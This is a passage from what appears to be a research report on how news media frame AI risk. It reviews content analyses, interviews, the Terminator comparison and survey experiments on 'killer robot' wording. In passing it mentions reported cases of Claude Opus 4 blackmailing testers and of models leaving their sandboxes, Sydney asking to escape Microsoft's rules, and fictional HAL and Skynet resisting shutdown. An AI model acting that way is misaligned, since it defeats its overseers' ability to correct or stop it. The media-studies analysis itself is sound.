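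In hand coding, people read each article and fill in a form. A trained coder would easily tell the two headlines apart and could also recognize ridicule. The main drawback is cost, which keeps most hand-coded samples to a few hundred articles. Coders also disagree, so researchers have several people label the same texts and measure how often they match. The results cover only the questions on the form, so if none is about whether an article explained how AI might escape control, the results won't include that information.

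### Newspapers before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles, from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found more than 8,000. Three paid online workers coded each paragraph by hand, rating its outlook from pessimistic to optimistic and marking any hopes or fears it expressed. Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

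Loss of control, one of the fears on the form, became more common, and its share of AI articles in the 2010s was more than three times its share in the 1980s. Even so, the workers marked it only 231 times in 30 years, in fewer than 3 of every 100 paragraphs. The true number is probably lower, because Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they tested this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it included did not belong. Requiring two votes removed these errors but also excluded 41 percent of the paragraphs that did belong. Because the fears were so rare, they preferred to include too many paragraphs.

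The 231 mentions also cover different kinds of story. Fast and Horvitz defined the category using the examples of Skynet and *Ex Machina*, a film about a humanoid robot. But one paragraph in it, from 2009, involves no film, robot or malice. It reports that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead people to lose control of systems doing everything "from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone". The total therefore does not show how many mentions used the killer-robot frame.

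Another paragraph, from 2015, attributes part of Musk's and Hawking's worry to machines that will make decisions without morality. Fast and Horvitz reasonably give it as an example of concern about ethics, but the form had no question about whether this explanation matched the one researchers give, in which the problem starts with what people leave out of the machine's goal.

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) randomly sampled 399 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, published between January 2009 and September 2018 in The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, USA Today and the New York Post. Three graduate students coded the articles. At least one benefit appeared in 211 articles and at least one risk in 190.

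The topics were much less evenly distributed. Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 articles, science and technology of 96, a threat from AI of 34, and science fiction of 15. If all 49 articles in the last two groups had used the killer-robot frame, which is unlikely, it would have dominated 12 percent of the sample. That limit doesn't cover passing mentions, such as a reference to the Terminator in a business story. Half of the threat stories also discussed benefits.

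Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically each article discussed each risk and benefit, on a three-point scale. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and the technology's shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit. Threats to human existence scored low, as did two categories close to the Pandora's box frame, "runaway train" and unforeseeable risk. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether reporters explained how AI could endanger humanity, and it suggests that they usually did not, in a period that includes Hawking's BBC interview and both open letters of 2015. The scale measures detail rather than accuracy, so a detailed but fanciful account of an attack by a robot army would presumably have scored well.

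British coverage also leaned toward business. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) tied nearly 60 percent of the articles in its sample to news from industry.

AI researchers have often complained that the press is hostile to their field, and Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested this with sentiment analysis. They scored New York Times coverage from 1956 to 2018 and a much broader collection of news from three months in 2017 and 2018, and found no negative bias in either. This is good evidence against the claim that AI news is mostly gloomy. It does not address the narrower complaint that stories about extinction get the argument wrong, because sentiment scores don't measure accuracy.

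In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used a computer program to sort 3,098 articles into 14 groups. The articles appeared between January 2010 and May 2021 in The New York Times, The Guardian and the technology outlets Wired and Gizmodo. The program gave most weight to words that were frequent in one article and rare in the others, then grouped articles with similar words. Nguyen and Hekman named each group based on its ten most typical words.

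The largest group, "Robots in Culture", has 691 articles, or 22 percent of the sample. It covers AI as a subject for artists as well as its general presence in society, and its typical words include "show", "fiction", "story", "book" and "art". Weapons, including killer robots, form a separate group of 110 articles, with "lethal", "ban" and "letter" among the typical words. The program compared only vocabulary, but it separated two subjects that many headline writers had merged in 2015.

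Nguyen and Hekman found that the coverage grew more critical over the decade, and that more than half of the articles referred to at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation. They identified risks with a dictionary of terms that did not cover loss of control, so an article that carefully explained Bostrom's paperclip machine would have counted as mentioning no risk unless it also mentioned something like privacy or racism.

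The sampled articles had 1,098 authors, but Cade Metz, who later reported Hinton's departure from Google, wrote nearly 200 of them for Wired and the Times. Sources are concentrated too. Brennen and others found in 2019 that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the space American and British news gave to such experts. A sample of thousands of articles may therefore reflect the habits of a few dozen people.

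*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers the last full year before ChatGPT began to affect the news. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37 percent. This gap is largely due to The Wall Street Journal, which published almost half of the articles and was by far the most favorable to AI. If each newspaper counts equally, the figures become 42 and 40 percent.

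The most common criticism, found in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. That is nearly the opposite of the technical argument, in which the system is dangerous because it is so competent. Unforeseen or "run-away train" risks appeared in 9 percent, and a threat to humanity's existence in only a few articles. Vicsek and colleagues hardly ever found the words "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", and the articles that used them tended to criticize them as hype. The Pandora's box frame appeared occasionally, as when a Washington Post writer feared that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but such passages were a very small part even of the Post's coverage.

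### What changed after ChatGPT

AI news coverage increased greatly after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 24,827 English-language articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from January 2018 to November 2023. Their sentiment program rated the coverage mostly neutral to positive, but neutral to negative on regulation and security.

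However, about 3,000 of these items, roughly one in eight, came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. One, headed "Treehouse Adopts AI to Help Students Prepare for the Next Great Technology Wave", counts the same as the Wall Street Journal article "How Worried Should We Be About AI's Threat to Humanity?" Companies use press releases to promote their products, so the overall tone is more cheerful than that of the coverage newspaper readers saw.

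*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzed 5,846 articles from 18 widely read free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The articles came from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release, and the monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. Software marked the semantic frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked out the frames related to danger, such as Warning, Weapon and Killing.

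The share of articles containing at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 percent before the release to 44.8 percent afterwards. Warnings tripled as a share of all frames, while the shares for weapons, killing and catastrophe stayed roughly the same, with no statistically significant change. This suggests that reporters did not turn to killer robots in large numbers.

Two researchers read 400 of the danger sentences to see what they were about. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger, rather than a defense against it, rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of the increase concerned practical matters such as fraud and cheating in exams. The rest came from unspecified threats, whose share roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. The most widely signed warnings of spring 2023 were similarly vague. The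 sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it includes hardly any coverage of that warning.

Ryazanov and colleagues analyzed only sentences that mention AI by name, so their method is particularly likely to miss explanations. A reporter who writes "AI could become dangerous" will often begin the next sentence with "It", and a sentence such as "It would pursue its goal even if people got hurt" would be left out.

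Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied headlines from the same twelve months. They collected 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, one national and one regional in each of five countries, and built an "AI anxiety" index from nine features of each headline. These include whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether it performs a human action, and whether the headline asks a question, refers to the future or names real people and places. They used principal component analysis to combine the features into a single score from 0 to 10. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 10.59 percent overall, with a rise of 61.41 percent in the regional papers and a fall of 6.82 percent in the national ones.

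Regional headlines did become more anxious, but probably by less than the regional figure suggests. Sanguinetti and Palomo also report the change for four of the five regional papers separately, and it ranges from 16 to 59 percent, so the group rose by more than any of the four did. The fifth, Ouest France, ran too few AI headlines to account for much of the difference. The likely explanation is that the papers' shares of the headlines changed. La Voz de Galicia, which had the least anxious headlines of the ten papers, ran 79 before ChatGPT, while the Manchester Evening News, which had the most anxious, ran very few. The Manchester paper then increased its output 27-fold, which would have raised the regional average even if no paper had changed how it wrote.

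Sanguinetti and Palomo plausibly attribute the rise to a lack of expertise at papers new to the subject. La Voz de Galicia had followed AI for some time and wrote about local projects and people. But the index doesn't measure only fear, since easy words, the pronoun "you" and an absence of names also raise the score. Its features are also only loosely related, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, while researchers often want at least 0.7.

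Sanguinetti and Palomo treat the portrayal of AI as an autonomous "alien" as a misconception and contrast it with the view, which they consider realistic, that people build and control these systems. They had the language model GPT-4o check each headline for four negative ideas, including that AI "can uprise and escape human control". An accurate headline about loss of control could therefore raise the score, just as a headline about a robot revolt would.

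*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) is the widest survey. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published from January 2022 to October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported harmful effects, briefly summarize each effect, and sort the summaries into categories. Societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation appeared in 50.6 percent of those articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of them, or about 2.8 percent of all the articles collected.

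Existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent of the articles that reported harms, and least common in Africa. Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned it somewhat more often than left-wing ones, at 9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent. The category covers extinction, loss of control and AI that acts against human interests, so these figures measure only how often the general subject came up. The labels were also rough. When Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 summaries, the model scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders had marked.

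A second study of the same period, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered six countries and used a different list of risks. Its category closest to this report's subject, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appears in 20.0 percent of the American articles that report harms. That category also includes ordinary unreliability, so the higher figure does not mean that Americans read three times as much about extinction. In left-leaning American outlets it covered complaints such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", and in right-leaning ones it covered mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilization. GPT-4o's labels for this category matched the human coders' almost perfectly, so this mix reflects the category's breadth rather than labeling errors.

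Nerlich's search of a press database had found about 200 British newspaper articles on AI and existential risk by June 2023, a small number compared with these totals. The 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues followed were publishing more than four times as many AI articles every month.

### Pictures

All of these researchers counted words. Ryazanov and colleagues left out pictures when they collected their articles, and Sanguinetti and Palomo say researchers should add images next. This matters because readers who scroll past a story see only its headline and picture, and the picture can contradict the text, as it did in Oxford University Press's interview with Bostrom.

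Editors have trouble illustrating misaligned optimization. The program that drains the town of water in that example would look like a pump or rows of numbers on a screen, neither of which makes much of a picture. Photographic agencies offer more striking images. In *Images of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Alberto Romele (2022) described the usual stock pictures, which feature androgynous faces, brains that are half flesh and half circuit, variations on Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, and a great deal of blue. Romele called these pictures a blind spot in AI ethics, which had paid hardly any attention to how people communicate about AI.

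A picture of a glowing face suggests that software has a mind, and one of two touching hands suggests the birth of a new being, but neither shows anyone under attack. Counting all humanlike machines would therefore overstate the killer-robot frame, although it would be a good measure of how often editors pictured AI with a body. To measure the frame, a coder would have to separate at least three kinds of picture: stills from films such as *The Terminator*, other machines with weapons or threatening poses, and humanlike machines that do nothing alarming.

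Text and pictures can also differ in the opposite way, as in AFP's December 2014 report, which opened with film villains but showed none in its pictures. Such examples do not establish how often text and pictures differ. None of the studies described here counted Terminators or humanoid robots in news pictures, so their figures apply to text alone.

### Rare in the news as a whole, prominent at certain moments

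Critics have described press coverage of AI as obsessed with killer robots, which can be true even if, as content analysts report, most of the coverage is about business. For each study, the table gives the measure closest to the killer-robot frame or to extinction.

| Study | Period | Closest measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | 1986–2016 | Loss of control | Under 3% of paragraphs |
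| Chuan and colleagues | 2009–2018 | Threat or science fiction as the main topic | 12% of articles |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 2010–2021 | AI weapons | 4% of articles |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021–2022 | Unforeseen or "run-away train" risk | 9% of articles |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Mentions of artificial general intelligence | 1.9% of articles |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 2022–2024 | Existential risk | 2.8% of articles |

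Stories of this kind are a small part of AI news. No row shows a share above one in eight, and the two that cover the ChatGPT period are below one in thirty. Each row measures something slightly different, and most include stories with no robot in them.

Killer robots may nonetheless be a large part of the news about AI extinction, which is what the critics were reading. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 stories about AI, 28 of them about existential risk, and killer robots appear in 14 of those 28 and in no others. A content analyst would report that killer robots appear in 1.4 percent of AI coverage, while a safety researcher who read only the existential risk stories would say they appear in half. Both would be correct, but the published studies give only the first kind of percentage. The 14 is invented, because none of these studies sorted the extinction stories by frame.

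Coverage of a topic can also grow sharply while its share of articles stays the same. Ryazanov and colleagues found artificial general intelligence in 1.9 percent of articles both in the six months before ChatGPT's release and in the six months after, but the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100.

Timing adds to the effect, because business news arrives steadily while warnings arrive in waves. Pattillo's list has 1,821 articles about the July 2015 weapons letter, many of them copies, and most appeared within days of one another. For about a week, a reader could reasonably have thought that AI news was all about autonomous weapons. By comparison, Chuan and colleagues found 2,485 articles mentioning artificial intelligence in five large American newspapers over almost ten years.

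None of these studies weighted articles by readership, so Vice's widely shared story about the drone would count the same as a press release that hardly anybody opened. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest adding the response on social media to their index, which would probably shift the results toward the more frightening stories.

Positive stories, which make up most AI news, are not necessarily accurate either. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite a study by Brennen and colleagues (2022), which found that British news encouraged readers to expect technologies able to solve nearly any problem. Such stories use the social progress frame, which shares with the killer-robot frame the assumption that AI is enormously powerful. Both frames leave out the people who choose what the system should do. Reading only enthusiastic coverage would prepare someone no better to understand misaligned optimization than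 reading only about robot armies.

### The question that nobody coded

None of these studies recorded whether an article explained misaligned optimization. Chuan and colleagues' specificity scores come closest, but they cover threats to human existence in general and stop in 2018. Allaham and colleagues put misalignment in the same existential category as nuclear war and the end of the human race. In their study, GPT-4o labeled short summaries of the harms, not the articles, so the summaries could have omitted a reporter's explanation.

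The omission arose because most of these researchers wanted to know whether the press was fair to AI as a technology, so they compared benefits with risks, or positive words with negative ones. Those comparisons put a careful article about misaligned optimization in the same category as a silly one about an uprising. Sanguinetti and Palomo tried instead to distinguish realistic from distorted coverage, but they used nine features of headline style and did not compare the headlines with any source.

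A suitable study would start with articles about existential risk or loss of control and have coders apply something like the six-point comparison to each. At the rate found in the 27 countries, a sample of 400 such articles would require a collection of about 14,500 articles about AI. Coders would not need to record sentiment. They would have to read whole articles, including sentences that call the system "it", and look at the picture and headline separately from the text, since editors often chose them without the reporter.

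Such a study would also need newer material, because none of the samples described here goes beyond 2024. They therefore exclude the stories about Claude Opus 4's blackmail and about models that left their sandboxes. In those stories, reporters had a documented experiment to explain instead of a prediction.

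## Interviews with researchers, reporters and campaigners

Scholars have interviewed AI researchers, technology reporters and campaigners against autonomous weapons to find out how robots end up in newspapers, because counting the robots does not explain this. Most interviewees thought the fault lay outside their own profession.

### What AI scholars dislike about AI stories

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020. The academics worked in computing, engineering, the social sciences, literature and other fields, and all had published on AI. The interviewers asked them which stories about AI people tell most often, how much these stories differ from reality, who appears in them and who tells them.

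All 25 thought that AI stories went to unhelpful extremes. They thought the hopeful stories were too optimistic or treated AI as magic, while the frightening ones showed machines taking over the world or ruining people's livelihoods. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies, all of which profit from attention.

The interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One described the usual story as a humanoid machine that is either a servant or a "warrior killer robot", and called it very common and very problematic. A scientist said that stories about AI uprisings are really about people, and suggested testing them by replacing the word "AI" with "software" to see whether they still make sense. It is a good test, because "software develops a hatred of mankind" sounds silly, while "software told to maximize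 a factory's output took the town's water" sounds like something that could happen soon.

Several interviewees also complained that these films often leave out the designers, programmers and operators, so the story becomes man against machine and nobody has to answer for what the machine does. This also removes the first of the six points, that people set the goal. One scientist instead attributed the behaviour of HAL, the computer in *2001*, to a programming mistake. HAL ranked the mission above the lives of the crew, which the scientist called "an error of specification". AFP's reporters had called HAL "psychotic" in 2014.

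Almost all of the academics thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. "It's going to be more like Google than like The Terminator," one said. Another said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contain "wonderful stories", which makes the danger easy to talk about but doesn't show that it is the greatest one. These academics were not complaining that reporters had garbled the argument, and would have objected even to an accurate article about Bostrom. They held a version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to AI's present harms.

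The interviewees spoke more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and some of their reasons are out of date. One scientist dismissed the threat as "absolute nonsense" because AI systems could do only narrow, specific tasks. Chubb and colleagues also point out that they studied what experts believed about AI stories, not the stories themselves. They asked about "dominant narratives", which invited people to name the most famous ones. Content analysts have since found that most AI news is about business and products, so the interviewees probably remembered the striking stories and forgot the dull ones.

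### Reporters, editors and their sources

Some reporters agree with part of this criticism. In the BBC's *Journalists are feeding the AI hype machine*, Melissa Heikkilä, a senior reporter at MIT Technology Review, calls AI "the best beat" but says that much of the wider coverage leaves a lot to be desired. She says journalists feed the hype by describing AI in human terms and mythologizing technology companies. Reporters can control the first of these, for example by not writing that a chatbot "wants" something.

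Many reporters who now cover AI are new to it. Cade Metz, one of the most prolific AI reporters, compares the technology's arrival to that of the internet in the 1990s. "It suddenly becomes part of everyone's beat," he says in The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026). According to the article, reporters have no standard guidelines to help them. This supports Sanguinetti and Palomo's explanation that regional newspapers ran anxious headlines because they had little experience of the subject.

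In *Mainstreaming AI*, Foxman and Nieborg (2026) write that specialist technology reporters do not drive editorial decisions and depend on a secretive industry for information. Newsrooms increasingly hire freelancers or expect one or two reporters to cover every important innovation. Freelancers are in a weak position to argue with an editor about a headline. Foxman and Nieborg draw heavily on their earlier research on video-game journalists, who they think are in much the same position, so their evidence about AI reporters is partly an analogy.

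Access to companies has become harder to get. Steven Levy, who has covered technology for more than four decades, recalled his first visit to Microsoft, in 1984, for the Columbia Journalism Review. He phoned to say he was coming, and the company said okay. He talked to Steve Ballmer and was then taken to Bill Gates's office, with no public-relations person in the room. Technology companies were small then, and nobody expects a large one to be so casual. But the loss of access matters for AI because the companies run many of the most important tests themselves. A reporter covering Claude Opus 4's blackmail had to start from what Anthropic chose to publish.

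For *Balancing Product Reviews, Traffic Targets, and Industry Criticism*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2020) interviewed British technology journalists and editors about these pressures. They concluded that technology journalism may struggle to become as critical as many people want because it is so closely tied to the industry. Blottiere (2023) conducted 14 interviews in Canada and described a cycle in which reporters there first used AI mainly as a catchword for a coming revolution, then turned to its failures when concrete results did not appear.

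Reporters' dependence on companies explains optimistic stories about AI better than frightening ones, since companies seldom issue press releases about AI's dangers. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* treats industry-led coverage as the main pattern, with "sensationalist coverage focused on killer robots" as an additional problem. Industry-led and frightening coverage overlapped in 2023, when the heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement and reporters who already relied on them for product news could quote them on the risk of extinction.

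Time pressure affects both kinds of story. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* suggests opening three news websites after a big company releases a model, because the stories will probably look alike. A reporter with an hour to write usually has the company's announcement, other outlets' versions and a few old quotations. That is enough to report that something happened, but explaining why a system might resist being switched off requires calling an expert.

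For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists, who rejected the label "media hype" and described their coverage as balanced and event-driven. They mostly saw AI as a practical tool for their newsrooms. The Chinese government has treated AI as a national priority since 2017, and earlier research cited by Kuai found that Chinese journalists criticize technology companies while presenting the state as a responsible guardian. The interviewees' views may therefore not reflect those of journalists in London or New York.

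Still, "event-driven" also fairly describes British and American coverage of AI risk, which came in waves after each warning. Kuai quotes a definition of media hype as a news wave that reinforces itself as outlets repeat and escalate one another's stories. By that definition, a wave could be hype even if every reporter in it was balanced.

#### Who controls which part of a story

Reporters decide whom to call, what to ask and which sentences to quote, but normally not how the story looks on the page. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter writes that editors usually choose the headlines, subheadings and images for opinion pieces. Authors who had written about autonomous weapons often told her they were surprised and dismayed to find their arguments "dressed up" in Hollywood pictures. Editors' choice of pictures depends in turn on what the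 picture agencies sell.

News agencies control the wording of the stories they send out, but not the headlines that local editors add, as the Canadian versions of the Associated Press story showed in July 2015.

A reader who sees only the headline and picture will therefore get none of the six points, even if a careful reporter keeps them all in the text. Training reporters would not solve this unless the editors who write headlines and choose pictures also knew the argument, or reporters had the right to see the page before it appears.

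Sometimes the reporter is responsible. In 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote about a long conversation with a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney. The chatbot declared its love for him, disparaged his wife and begged to be free of Microsoft's rules. Roose wrote that the conversation had left him "deeply unsettled". Foxman and Nieborg ask why he chose those prompts, and think he seems to have arranged the exchange to disturb his readers. A reporter who questions a chatbot is running a small experiment, so readers need to know the conditions, as they do for a company's test.

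### How campaigners came to say "killer robots"

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and observed its main events. Her findings complicate the common belief that the campaign's name brought references to films into the news.

Carpenter found that reporters were using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to describe autonomous weapons as early as 2007. Scientists worried about such weapons, organized as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asked disarmament organizations for help. The organizations refused because they feared the hype would lead people to dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. The campaign against these weapons did not start until April 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm, and the film comparisons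 may have delayed it by several years.

The campaigners then adopted the language that had frightened them. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, compared this to advice from a *Game of Thrones* character: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He argued that science fiction was an obvious subject people were avoiding, and that it was best to mention it briefly and then turn to the real world.

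The campaign put "killer robots" in the titles of its press releases because ordinary people would understand it, but used "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" in reports and in meetings with governments and military lawyers. It also had a friendly robot mascot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said the first press release had stated that the subject was not the Terminator. She said the "silly headlines" showed that the media "haven't grown up on this issue yet."

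The name helped attract attention, but news outlets illustrated their stories with pictures the campaigners did not want. When experts and delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014, the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a similar headline and an image from *The Terminator*.

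Science fiction could also help inside the meetings. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter describes how silly references eased heated arguments and made people who disagreed strongly feel they belonged to the same nerdy group. But science fiction also gave opponents an easy way to discredit the campaign. In Geneva the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defends autonomous weapons, accused the campaign of "pathos" and "hype". Another expert, Nils Melzer, began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned either film in arguments on the floor, and the people who did were using it against them.

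The campaigners Carpenter quotes regret what editors did with the name, but not the name itself. However, they were explaining their strategy after it had put their issue before the United Nations, and people tend to remember successful decisions as more deliberate than they were. Carpenter is also sympathetic to the campaign. Her claim that the media and independent bloggers did most of the "sci-fi framing" is based on close observation, not a count.

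The name also caused problems for people outside the campaign, because by July 2015 a headline writer had used it for Hawking's warning about AI in general.

### Is it like the *Terminator*?

People who explain AI risk face the same choice between using the *Terminator* films and disowning them. Anthis et al. found that one of the main difficulties for the AI professionals they interviewed was explaining AI to friends, family and colleagues. They note that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on familiar frames, but that familiar ideas can also be useful starting points. People who write about AI risk have argued over whether the films are an obstacle or a useful starting point.

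Most well-known explainers of AI risk reject the comparison with *The Terminator*. On a podcast in March 2021, host Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked journalist Kelsey Piper whether that was for real. Piper replied that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator*, and that films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject by making it seem ridiculous. In a 2018 interview with writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

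A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who uses the name skluug, and who claims no expertise, thinks that Piper should have said yes. Leaving out the time travel, skluug reduces both the *Terminator* films and the real concern to the same two claims: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. skluug also points out that Skynet does not hate anyone, and suggests that critics who complain about hatred may be thinking of *The Matrix*. In the first *Terminator* film, Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, it fights back when its operators panic and try to pull the plug. This is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

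The table applies the six-point comparison to Skynet's story, a picture of the Terminator, and HAL's story as skluug and the scientist interviewed by Chubb and colleagues explain it.

| Point | Skynet's story | Picture of the Terminator | HAL's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-set goal | Implied: people put it in charge of defense | No | Yes: the mission |
| Faulty specification | No | No | Yes: the mission outranks the crew |
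| Absence of malice or consciousness | No malice, but it becomes "self aware" | No | No malice |
| Danger without a robot body | Partly: a network that sends robots | No | Yes: a ship's computer |
| Uncertainty and timing | No: an exact date in August 1997 | No | No |
| Remedy | Pulling the plug, which fails | No | Shutting it down |

The usual complaint about malice in the films is wrong, as skluug argues. But the films don't explain what Skynet's makers left out of its goal, so viewers learn only that the makers should not have built it or should not have trusted it with the weapons. Skynet changes when it becomes self-aware, which the technical argument does not require.

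Skluug and Yudkowsky are also talking about different things, since Skluug is discussing the film's plot and Yudkowsky was complaining about the picture. A picture of a metal skeleton with a gun shows none of the plot, so a reporter who adds it is relying on readers to remember a few lines of dialogue from decades ago.

In a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", Dylan Matthews wrongly described Skynet as something people had built on purpose to slaughter people. A commenter, evidently Matthews, acknowledged in a reply to skluug's post that he hadn't seen the film in a while. The article also summarized a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people, but Christiano later confirmed that he had meant power in general, with control of the military as a central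 example. In insisting that the danger was unlike the *Terminator*, Matthews made it sound less violent than Christiano had.

HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be a better comparison for a reporter who wants one from a film. It has no humanoid body, and it turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it takes as a threat to the mission people gave it. But fewer people will think of HAL first. The academics Chubb and colleagues interviewed named *The Terminator* more often, and one of them said that the words "artificial intelligence" call that film to mind.

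Skluug's other arguments are about strategy. One is that people find the *Terminator* plot silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it, so an expert who denies the resemblance and then describes a machine exterminating humanity will only confuse them. This is a strong argument against flatly denying the resemblance, but an expert could just as easily say which parts of the film are right and which are wrong.

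Another view is that films can help a cause. Skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects from space hitting the Earth, drew a lot of attention around the time asteroid defense was winning political support. But people had also recently seen a comet hit Jupiter on the news, so the films had a real event to build on. Ord was not optimistic about repeating that success with other catastrophic risks.

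## Experiments on killer-robot words and film images

Both sides in the argument over *Terminator* comparisons assumed that the films affect readers, and disagreed only about whether the effect is useful. Researchers can test that assumption with a survey experiment. They randomly give respondents different words or pictures and compare the answers, so a difference too large to be chance must come from what respondents were shown. In the experiments so far, calling a weapon a killer robot or showing people a Terminator has changed opinions very little, while giving people new information has changed them more.

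### The "killer robot" label

When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, critics accused it of using its name to scare people. Carpenter tested this the same year with a YouGov survey that asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines decide whom to attack. She reported the results in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. 55 percent opposed such weapons, most of them strongly, and 26 percent were at least somewhat in favor. One undecided respondent wrote that the idea sounded like "the terminator in real life."

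Carpenter described an experiment within the survey in another post on Duck of Minerva. Half of the respondents read a question about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". She also asked whether people supported the campaign, using its real name for half of them and calling it a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons for the rest. The answers hardly differed. But with 500 people in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so Carpenter could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

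The average could also stay the same if the name frightened some people and amused as many others. A reader of the post suggested that a comic-book name might make people take the issue less seriously, and Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test for that as well as for fear.

Kevin Young and Carpenter added films to the test in a 2018 paper, which they summarized for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The order made no significant difference overall, and neither did the label. The finding about the label confirms an "earlier exploratory analysis", apparently of the same survey, so the two should probably count as one piece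 of evidence.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were the exception. They were more opposed to the weapons in general, and even more so if they answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter randomized only the order of the questions, and people who choose to watch many such films may differ from others in ways that also affect their views on weapons. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans mostly fear the weapons themselves, and noted that few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their answers.

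That conclusion fits the data, but the experiment tested only whether a reminder of the films changes opinions, not how decades of watching them had already shaped those opinions. In a book passage quoted by the Estonian defense think tank ICDS (2018), Scharre writes that he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate" on these weapons, and wonders whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the films. No survey can answer this, because researchers have no comparison group of Americans who grew up without the Terminator.

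### What people believe the weapons will do

People's opinions on autonomous weapons change when they hear claims about how the weapons would work. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz defended an experiment in which he had given some respondents no context and others a scenario. Support for developing the weapons rose when the scenario said they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that public opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that such weapons violate the public conscience. That phrase has legal weight because the Martens Clause of the Hague Convention on the laws of war refers to the "dictates of the public conscience".

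In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer. She noted that Horowitz's respondents opposed the weapons by 48 percent to 38 when they were given no scenario. Her main complaint was that his scenarios all favored the weapons. If she had described weapons that "turned on their masters", she wrote, he would have been the first to object.

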